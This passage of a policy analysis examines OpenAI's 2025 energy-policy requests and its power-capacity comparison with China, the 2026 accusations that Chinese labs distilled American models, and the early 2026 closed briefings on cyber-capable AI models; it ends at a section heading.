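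The phrase came from *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), an infrastructure plan OpenAI had published the month before. OpenAI's blog post about the letter, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, called electrons "the new oil".

Readers can check OpenAI's two main figures against public sources. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) lists 51.2 gigawatts of new American capacity in *Utility-Scale Capacity Additions, Retirements and Changes by Energy Source, 2024*. *Monthly China Energy Update* (Wang, 2025) gives 429 gigawatts for China, based on Chinese government data.

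Lehane was less careful with a third number, writing that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and that the US contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". 51 GW is 12% of China's 429 GW, although the sentence reads as if it were 12% of the world total. IRENA's *Record-Breaking Annual Growth in Renewable Power Capacity* (2025) reports 585 GW of new renewable capacity, 92.5% of all additions worldwide, which implies a total of about 632 GW. On that basis China's share was about 68% and America's 8%, so the letter understated the gap. The September plan had cited the International Energy Agency for the 12%, so the figure may have started as a share of growth in electricity use rather than capacity.

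### The requests

| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | Figure attached |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A national target for new energy capacity | 100 gigawatts a year |
| Tax credits | Extend the chip factory credit to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers | The credit is worth 35% |
| Loans and grants | Support for makers of transformers, cables, copper, steel and similar goods | No sum; delivery times cut from years to months |
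| Transmission | Federal loans and grants, and more federal power to approve lines that states block | No sum; one Midwestern line took 13 years |
| Raw materials | A strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials | No size; would build on plans for a $1 billion minerals reserve |
| Grid connection | Enforced deadlines, a fast track for simple projects, and early connection for data centers that can cut their use | None |
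| Permitting | Faster reviews under environmental, clean air and clean water laws | Praised an earlier two-year target |
| Classified computing | "Classified Stargate", secure data centers built with private money for government AI | None |

Lehane also repeated OpenAI's March request for protection from state AI laws.

Lehane put no total cost on the package. OpenAI said its Stargate data center sites would bring more than $400 billion in investment over three years. If all of it qualified for a 35% tax credit, the credit alone would cost the government $140 billion in revenue. Some of that spending wouldn't qualify, but other companies would claim the credit too. Lehane did estimate the benefits, citing an internal OpenAI analysis that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years. He gave no method, so officials couldn't check the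 estimate.

### What the new plants produce

Capacity is the most power a plant can generate at one moment. A solar farm produces nothing at night, while a nuclear reactor runs almost all the time. Comparing them fairly requires multiplying each plant's capacity by its capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it produces over a year.

The Chinese capacity factors below are each source's 2024 output in Wang's tables divided by the most its average capacity that year could have produced. Most of the American factors are EIA figures for 2024 quoted by the renewable energy campaign SUN DAY (2026). The American gas figure comes from a copy of EIA data in the forum post *US Electricity*. It covers only efficient combined-cycle plants, so it overstates the American total.

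| Source | China: added (GW) | Factor | Average output (GW) | US: added (GW) | Factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277.2 | 13.0% | 36.0 | 31.1 | 23.2% | 7.2 |
| Wind | 79.3 | 23.4% | 18.6 | 5.2 | 34.3% | 1.8 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 54.1 | 49.6% | 26.8 | 2.5 | 59.7% | 1.5 |
| Hydro | 14.4 | 34.1% | 4.9 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Nuclear | 3.9 | 85.7% | 3.3 | 1.1 | 90.8% | 1.0 |
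| Batteries and other | n/a | n/a | n/a | 11.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| **Total** | **429** | **21%** | **about 90** | **51** | **22%** | **about 11.5** |

China's 429 gigawatts of new capacity produce about 90 gigawatts on average, and America's 51 gigawatts produce about 11.5. China's lead is therefore 8.4 to 1 by capacity and 7.8 to 1 by output. Capacity figures overstate the lead only slightly, despite China's heavy use of solar, because most new American capacity was solar panels and batteries, and batteries only store power.

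The calculation assumes that new plants run as much as existing ones. Actual output gives a rough check on this assumption. Carbon Brief's *Record surge of clean energy in 2024 halts China’s CO2 rise* reports that China's non-fossil generation grew by more than 500 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 57 gigawatts, compared with a total of 63 gigawatts in the table's non-fossil rows.

The two countries' totals also include different things. The American figure includes batteries and doesn't subtract the 10.7 gigawatts of plants that closed, while China's is a net increase and leaves out the 36 gigawatts of batteries China installed. Both differences make the gap look smaller than it was. But about 40% of China's new solar was on rooftops and other small sites, which EIA's table doesn't count for the US. Without that small-scale solar, China's additions would average about 75 gigawatts,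 still more than six times America's.

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The plants China added in one year could therefore supply all of these data centers and have a lot of power left over, while the American additions could supply about a fifth of them.

Most of China's new electricity went to other uses, though. Chinese consumption rose by 6.8% in 2024 to 9.85 trillion kilowatt-hours, according to the China Electricity Council's annual report on the power industry, *2024年电力行业经济运行报告*. That increase averages about 71 gigawatts, or four-fifths of what the new plants can produce. Factories, homes and electric cars used much of it.

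China could generate more power from its existing plants. Its coal and gas plants ran at about half their capacity in 2024, and raising that by four percentage points would yield another 58 gigawatts, though it would burn more fuel and cause more pollution. Fortune (2025) quotes David Fishman, an energy consultant in Shanghai, as saying that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, never falls below 80% to 100%, compared with about 15% on American regional grids. The comparison is somewhat unfair because China's margin includes solar panels that produce nothing on a winter evening. Chinese demand peaked at about 1,450 gigawatts in 2024, and counting only thermal, hydro and nuclear plants, the margin was about a third, which is still comfortable.

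### Power or chips

Lehane treated China's power supply as a threat to the American lead in AI without asking whether Chinese AI companies were short of power, and they mostly weren't. Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting a new data center to the grid was "a non-issue in China", according to Energy Connects' reprint of the article, *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the world's data center demand.

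Chips are scarcer than electricity in China. Miller (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that America had a substantial lead in computing power and China led in electrical power. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China could not make advanced AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs. The committee favors tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress this weakness, but Chinese companies' large orders for Nvidia's H20 support its conclusion.

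The chips available to China also need little electricity. An H20 draws up to 400 watts, so the million that Chinese companies reportedly received in 2024 would use up to 0.4 gigawatts, or perhaps 0.8 with servers and cooling. That is about 1% of the average output of the power plants China built that year. With so few chips, China gains almost nothing in AI from another 100 gigawatts of generation.

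Cheap power makes Huawei's less efficient chips easier to tolerate. That advantage would matter more if China obtained many more chips, whether from Huawei or through the H200 sales that Washington approved in January 2026. Lehane's warning is much more plausible as a forecast about that situation than as a description of 2025. But the forecast depends on chip supply, and he didn't discuss how many chips China had or was likely to get.

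### The American shortage

The case for most of OpenAI's requests rests on conditions in the United States and would be just as strong if China had added no generating capacity. American developers have the chips but struggle to get the power to run them. Energy Connects reports that some utilities tell new data centers to wait years for a connection, and that grid faults have disconnected data centers in northern Virginia, the industry's largest hub. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that it was "extremely common" for energy to determine how fast AI developers could grow.

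Equipment is scarce too. Lehane wrote that waits for critical equipment often exceeded two years. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, said in December 2025 that its orders stretched into 2029. Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, citing Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron, reports that developers had delayed or canceled about half of the American data centers scheduled to open, partly because of shortages of electrical components.

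OpenAI committed to 10 gigawatts of data centers through Stargate, and data centers run day and night. At full load, those sites would use almost all the electricity that the American power plants added in 2024 can produce. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, expected data centers to account for 38% of the growth in American electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, compared with 6% in China.

A national target addresses this only crudely, because the shortages are local. A new solar farm in Texas, for example, would not supply a data center in Virginia. The target also doesn't specify what kind of plant to build. At the American capacity factors in the table, 100 gigawatts of capacity would produce an average of 23 gigawatts if it were all solar and 91 if it were all nuclear.

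The proposal on flexible demand was better suited to the problem. A data center that agrees to cut its power use when the grid is under strain could connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. Grid operators build for a few hours of peak demand, so they have spare capacity at other times. Texas already connects power plants on similar terms, and OpenAI said it designed its data centers to reduce their load.

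Lehane said little about how China had added power so fast, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI calls on U.S. to build 100 gigawatts of additional power* criticized the omission. Solar and wind made up 83% of China's new capacity. OpenAI's September plan had instead called the gap "most striking in new and advanced technologies" and pointed to China's 33 nuclear reactors under construction, though nuclear was under 1% of what China added in 2024. An obvious lesson from China's record was to build solar and wind faster, but the Trump administration opposed renewables. OpenAI was seeking favors from that administration, so it had good reason to leave them out. Michael Davidson, who studies energy policy at UC San Diego, told Bloomberg that the government was hurting the country by making it harder for renewables to meet data center demand.

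Faster permits have drawbacks for other people. In March 2026 the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee published a letter challenging OpenAI over the health and climate effects of new gas plants for its data centers. Lehane's proposals on clean air rules would make such plants quicker to build, but he didn't weigh their pollution against the benefits.

### The "backstop" dispute

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made her "backstop" remark at a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November, nine days after the letter. She was describing a guarantee that would make it easier to finance data center chips, and she answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

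With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders then accept a lower interest rate, and taxpayers pay nothing unless the project fails. Critics took Friar's use of the word "backstop" as a request for a bailout arranged in advance. She soon wrote that the word had "muddied the point". The next day, David Sacks ruled out a bailout and Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted no guarantees for its data centers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that White House officials had indicated they were not considering a backstop for AI infrastructure loans.

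Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with *Electrons Are Destiny*, published less than two months earlier. In that paper, OpenAI supported guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips, and listed lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. Friar's answer was much closer to OpenAI's written policy than Altman's correction was.

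Altman's statement also did not withdraw the request for a 35% tax credit. The credit would cost taxpayers money even if a data center succeeded, while a guarantee might never cost them anything.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November to ask what support they planned for AI companies and whether they had met with OpenAI to discuss it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not replied when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman on 28 January. She noted that Altman's statement rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not industry-wide guarantees, which would also benefit OpenAI. She asked for the dates and participants of any talks with the government about loan guarantees, and whether OpenAI still wanted the tax credit for data centers.

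Warren overstated one point by describing the October letter as a request for a federal backstop. The loan guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers of materials and grid equipment. The September plan would have supported her claim better, but she didn't cite it.

Her estimate of a gap of up to $300 billion in OpenAI's finances was also rough. She compared the company's $1.4 trillion in spending commitments with its projected revenue of $1.1 trillion from 2028 to 2033. This leaves out the $90 billion OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, but it also assumes the company could spend all its revenue on infrastructure. Her concern was still reasonable. OpenAI's commitments far exceeded its income, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so it had a strong interest in persuading the government that its data centers were a matter of national security.

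### The figures return in February 2026

OpenAI used the comparison again in a memo to the House Select Committee on 12 February 2026, mainly written to accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. According to the Italian news agency AGI, OpenAI cited Bloomberg for the claim that China had added 543 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, compared with 51 in the United States, and gave a figure of 429 gigawatts for China in 2024.

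The Chinese figure for 2025 matches official data. The American figure of 51 gigawatts is probably a year old, since it matches EIA's total for 2024. EIA put additions in 2025 at about 53 gigawatts, which would lower the ratio only slightly, from 10.6 to 10.2.

OpenAI also disclosed in the memo that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. It said this was still too little to meet demand and that the shortage had slowed the release of new features. Outsiders can't easily verify that claim, but it is more direct evidence of an American power or equipment shortage than anything about China's grid.

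### What OpenAI had received by late 2026

OpenAI made the most progress where the government was already acting. As Lehane acknowledged, the Energy Department had asked federal regulators the week before the letter to write standard rules for connecting large power users. In December 2025 the regulators ordered PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, to set rules for data centers beside power plants. In November 2025 the department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. In February 2026 Trump announced a critical minerals stockpile backed by a $10 billion federal loan, much larger than the reserve Lehane had mentioned. Carmakers and other manufacturers also wanted the stockpile, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

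The larger requests were less successful. There is no public sign that Congress has extended the tax credit for chip factories to data centers or that the White House has adopted the target of 100 gigawatts a year. Congress also has not given companies the requested protection from state laws.

The government did move toward more computing power for secret work. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. OpenAI had proposed classified data centers for a similar purpose, but funded with private capital. Four days after the report, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress that a one-time funding request was not enough. He urged them to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers and power for government AI, and compared it to the national oil reserve. He argued mostly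 from the danger of cyberattacks, named no sum, and did not mention China.

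## The 2026 reports that Chinese companies copy American models

In its February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its next model on the outputs of American models. Unlike the memo's power figures, this accusation relied mostly on evidence that outsiders couldn't see because it was on OpenAI's servers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a small model is asked for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. It adds 20% back and answers $48, which is wrong. A stronger model explains that $40 is 80% of the original price, divides $40 by 0.8 and gets $50. A developer can collect thousands of problems with the stronger model's worked solutions and train the small model to predict those solutions word by word. The small model learns to solve similar problems with new numbers. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and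 the small one the student.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She stressed that distillation can't steal a whole model, because the teacher's parameters never leave its owner's computers. But it can produce training data that would otherwise be slow or expensive to make. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or remove errors from its training data.

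Distillation is ordinary practice when the teacher model's owner allows it. Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. Academics often distill commercial models for research, and companies mostly accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a competing product.

OpenAI's terms let customers own what its models write for them but forbid them to use it to develop a competing model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company that opens accounts under false names to train its own chatbot is therefore breaking a contract. It is less clear whether the company is also stealing. Toner thought recreating a competitor's training data could count as taking a trade secret by improper means, but courts have not settled the question.

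Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, an awkward question for the American companies. OpenAI had called its own training on books and articles fair use, and DeepSeek could say the same about training on ChatGPT's answers. The American companies can reply that they never agreed to serve these customers, whose use of false names makes the copying look worse, but many authors also never agreed to the use of their books.

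### What OpenAI told the House committee

The accusation dated from January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. That month, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but he didn't produce any. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI would find it difficult to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

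After R1's release, the House Select Committee asked OpenAI to look into DeepSeek's use of American technology, according to a somewhat garbled account by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. In April 2025 the committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. Its report relied partly on a statement from OpenAI.

OpenAI went further in its February 2026 memo. It wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models "for distillation in programmatic ways", as The News quotes it. OpenAI made a weaker claim about other Chinese companies and university laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI described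 their activity as the kind that would be "highly beneficial" for building a competing model, which doesn't establish that they built one.

OpenAI inferred from this that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI could see only the prompts from the accounts and its models' answers, not which answers DeepSeek kept, which model it trained on them, or how much that model improved. Some of the activity could have had another purpose, such as comparing DeepSeek's models with ChatGPT, though OpenAI's statement about the code suggests that not all of it did. Committee members couldn't settle the question themselves because OpenAI did not publish the underlying records.

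DeepSeek had denied part of the charge five months earlier. In material that accompanied their September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model, V3, had learned from web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told the journal's reporters that he couldn't be completely sure about R1. But other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's data. The denial covered R1, while the 2026 memo was largely about R1's successor. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the memo.

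The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded the same day that the Chinese Communist Party's playbook was to "steal, copy, and kill", and said Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek" (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's request on distillation was much milder. It asked the government to work with industry on norms and best practices for defending against it.

### Anthropic's numbers

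On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of improperly distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It also said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so this is weaker evidence than the links to specific employees.

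Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much text each company collected. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted by CNAS, put the total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table shows each company's total at this average, compared with the examples DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens.

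| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |

DeepSeek, the company that worried Washington most, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. CNAS wrote that the tokens would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude" even if the three companies divided them. An equal division would give each company only 8 to 21 times as many, and DeepSeek's actual share was probably smaller than R1's set of examples. This estimate assumes that all three companies had exchanges of similar length, and it covers only the activity that Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have collected more from other American companies.

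Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip controls. It wrote that rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models, so people were wrong to take it as proof that the controls had failed. It gave no measurement of that dependence. In 2025 it had presented R1 as evidence that the controls worked, so it has now used Chinese progress to support them in two different ways, without saying what kind of progress would count against them.

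Anthropic also argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit copying too. This is only partly right, because Claude runs on chips in the data centers that serve Anthropic's customers, and a Chinese developer needs its own chips only to train on Claude's answers. CNAS describes this as an attraction of distillation, since it saves scarce Chinese computing power for other work. Tighter chip controls could therefore make copying more tempting.

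### From the companies to the White House

Congress and the White House acted within ten weeks of OpenAI's memo. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Select Committee held a hearing on Chinese copying the next day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess such copying, publish a list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them.

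On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memo to the heads of federal departments. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarizes his claim that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. He promised to share information with American developers, help them detect copying and explore ways to hold the offenders accountable. The memo imposed no sanctions and did not bind companies.

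Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to the companies' complaints. The response is also better evidence of their influence than the easier permits in the AI Action Plan, because few people outside the AI companies and their cloud suppliers could have detected the copying. Kratsios also offered much the same cooperation that OpenAI had requested. But Sacks had believed the accusation since January 2025, so the companies didn't have to convince everyone in the White House.

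As officials and experts repeated the claim, it began to look better supported than it was. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the April hearing that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's 2025 finding on DeepSeek. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He cited two articles, one about OpenAI's investigation and one about Sacks's remark, so the committee was hearing OpenAI's accusation again, with the committee's 2025 report added as support.

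Kratsios said the government had information about the campaigns, but the public can't tell whether it came from intelligence agencies or from the companies. Anthropic had already said it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities". In April it also began exchanging information about copying with OpenAI and Google through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Agreement among the three would be stronger evidence if each had identified the same Chinese company before they exchanged information.

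### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight language model so far, and cost several times less to use than its American competitors. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests but trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

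Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He didn't publish the information behind either accusation.

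If Moonshot had large numbers of GB300s, its computing power could explain much of K3's improvement, and the obvious response would be to enforce chip controls better. If most of the improvement came from Fable, Anthropic's account security would matter more. Both the chips and Fable could have contributed, but Kratsios didn't indicate how much each did.

*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source for K3 because the two models came out so close together. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot presented K3. Moonshot would have had little time to build a huge model from scratch with Fable's help, but it could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. It could also have learned from older Claude models, which were the subject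 of Anthropic's February accusation.

Some public evidence suggested a connection between K3 and Claude. A screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude spread online, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. A model can learn to do this from Claude conversations posted on the web, so the finding doesn't establish deliberate copying. DeepSeek's V3 had often called itself ChatGPT, possibly for the same reason. Greenblatt's finding is also weak evidence that the source was Fable in particular, since older Claude models also call themselves Claude.

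Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. In AI, a watermark usually means a hidden pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's text. Finding one would be better evidence of copying than a model using the wrong name, but Bessent gave no details and may have been using the word more loosely. He threatened to impose sanctions and to add companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Neither he nor Kratsios announced a penalty at the time.

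Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, Hamit reported. Beijing had earlier called such accusations groundless and credited Chinese progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the American campaign as a sign of deeper unease about China's open models. Even if that is right about Washington's motives, it doesn't rebut the evidence about the accounts.

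### How much of China's progress copying explains

Researchers mostly agree that Chinese companies distill American models, but disagree about how much it helps. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it didn't work. It cites a Fudan researcher who said Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also cites measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular tests. CNAS adds that China's industry for expert-written training data is less developed, so Chinese companies may depend more on American models for that data.

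These are good reasons to think distillation helps, but they don't show how much. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American test scores doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at abstract puzzles, but that may be because programming is easier to copy or because Chinese companies care more about it.

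Mahmood claimed that Chinese AI is "largely founded" on distillation. He argued mainly that the best Chinese models consistently stay a few months behind American ones, and he thought independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But companies that are behind can also keep pace by reading published research, hiring experienced people and avoiding the leader's mistakes. Mahmood admitted that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

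Toner gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a more convincing account. She said distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so closely. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including Chinese innovation. She also warned that American companies could lose secrets through hacking and dishonest employees. In January 2026 a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets.

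The amounts of data fit Toner's view. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any specialized training. Even 400 billion tokens, the top estimate for all three companies in Anthropic's report, would be less than 3% of that. Good answers from Claude improve a model much more per token than ordinary web pages do, especially in the last stages of training, so the effect could still be large. But a company needs a strong base model to benefit from them, and it can't build one from 3% of the data.

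Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, had offered another explanation for DeepSeek's success. Two weeks before OpenAI's memo, he wrote to the Commerce Department to complain that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). If Nvidia's engineers made DeepSeek's training more efficient, their help explains some of the success that others attributed to distillation.

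In 2025 OpenAI cited R1 as evidence that America's lead was small and shrinking. The more Chinese progress depends on copying American models, the weaker this part of the race narrative becomes, because a company that learns mostly by copying can stay close behind but will find it hard to get ahead. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios wrote in April that copied models lacked the full capabilities of the originals. ASIS International adds that he thought they could look comparable on selected tests. If he is right, those tests make China look closer to America than it is.

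CNAS thinks America could still lose its lead through copying, because Chinese companies keep what they have learned, copy from one another, and may soon have models that help with AI research. That is possible, but it suggests that building American models faster won't secure the lead either, since each new model would also give Chinese companies a better model to copy.

### Who gains from restricting Chinese models

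Chinese open-weight models take business from American companies that charge for access. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that Airbnb and other large American firms had begun using Chinese models for work such as customer support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain customers if the government made Chinese models illegal or harder to use. OpenAI had already suggested in its March 2025 submission that America and its closest allies bar Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

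Before the 2026 accusations, a December 2025 defense law had already required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's products off its systems. Even if DeepSeek never copied anything, a military has good reason not to depend on software from a rival country. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a much broader ban on importing Chinese AI, which critics feared could make downloading DeepSeek a crime.

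Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had strong reasons to oppose broad limits on open-weight models:

- **Nvidia** sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and open-weight models let many more organizations run their own. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, called Chinese open-source AI "a catalyst for global progress" in July 2025. According to Moolenaar's letter, Nvidia said it had worked with DeepSeek to promote the "ecosystem flywheel", meaning that more developers on its chips would lead to more software and more customers.
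- **Microsoft** rents out other companies' models through its Azure cloud service. It added R1 nine days after the model's release, while it was helping OpenAI investigate DeepSeek. As CNAS points out, cloud companies benefit from offering the widest possible choice and don't need any one developer to stay ahead.
- **Meta** published its Llama models openly and made most of its money from advertising, so free models didn't threaten its main business as they did OpenAI's. It had told the White House in 2025 that limits on American open models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. A rule against Chinese open-weight models could also have become a precedent for restricting Meta's own.

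Open-weight models also benefit the public, whatever these companies' motives. Researchers can examine the models, and small businesses can run them without sending their data to another company.

In July 2026 the Trump administration tried to satisfy both sides. It supported open-weight models, including small ones made by legitimate distillation, but condemned large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios thought this distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

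Sanctions on a company that copied would fit the complaint better than a general ban, and would make copying less profitable. Neither would do much to reduce the danger OpenAI and Anthropic stressed most, that copied models lack safeguards against misuse such as biological weapons. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people anywhere can keep copies, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to obey an American ban. The commercial effect would be much more certain, because large American companies would stop using the model.

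The Model Theft Act could also give OpenAI and Anthropic influence over which of their competitors the government punishes. Officials would decide which foreign companies had copied American models, and much of the evidence would come from the American companies' own records. Toner raised a related concern, telling senators that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about the risks of their models.

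## The 2026 closed briefings on the companies' own models

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began warning officials that their own newest models could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which had previously taken skilled hackers. In most earlier briefings, the threat came from China, and the company wanted money or lighter rules. The officials briefed in 2026 could keep the companies' new models off the market.

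| Dates in 2026 | Who took part | What the company wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–23 April | OpenAI with federal cyber staff; OpenAI and Anthropic with House committee staff | Government users for OpenAI's model; no known request to the committee | A supportive statement from the committee's chairman |
| 17 April–30 June | Anthropic with the White House, Congress and several agencies | Freedom to sell its models; binding rules for every developer | Export controls for 18 days, then release; no binding rules |
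| June–9 July | OpenAI with the commerce and treasury secretaries | Public release of GPT-5.6 | A limited release, then a public one 13 days later |
| 29–30 July | Sam Altman with the same two secretaries and lawmakers | Quick approval of Astra, OpenAI's next model | A government review, then release from September |

### The April sessions

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but didn't sell it to the public, citing the risk of cyberattacks. It gave access to about 40 companies and organizations. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered to users it had vetted.

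On 21 April OpenAI demonstrated its model in Washington to about 50 people who defend federal computer systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Chris Lehane told them that OpenAI's approach would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company hoped to work with departments on their most important uses and set up channels for sharing threat information. That week OpenAI also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so they could sign up. The briefings were sales meetings as well as warnings, since OpenAI was offering its model as the defense against similar models.

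Two days later, each company gave a separate classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The original report, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), relies on a committee aide and short statements from the companies. The aide said the briefings covered what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on the White House memo that Michael Kratsios had sent out the same day about Chinese copying of American models. Axios reported no request from either company.

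Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, responded that partnerships with industry help "support and protect American AI development" while China seeks an advantage by any means. He may well have believed that before the briefings, but he had the race with China in mind even when the subject was what American models could do to American infrastructure.

OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week, and Anthropic described such briefings as regular.

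### How officials learned about Mythos

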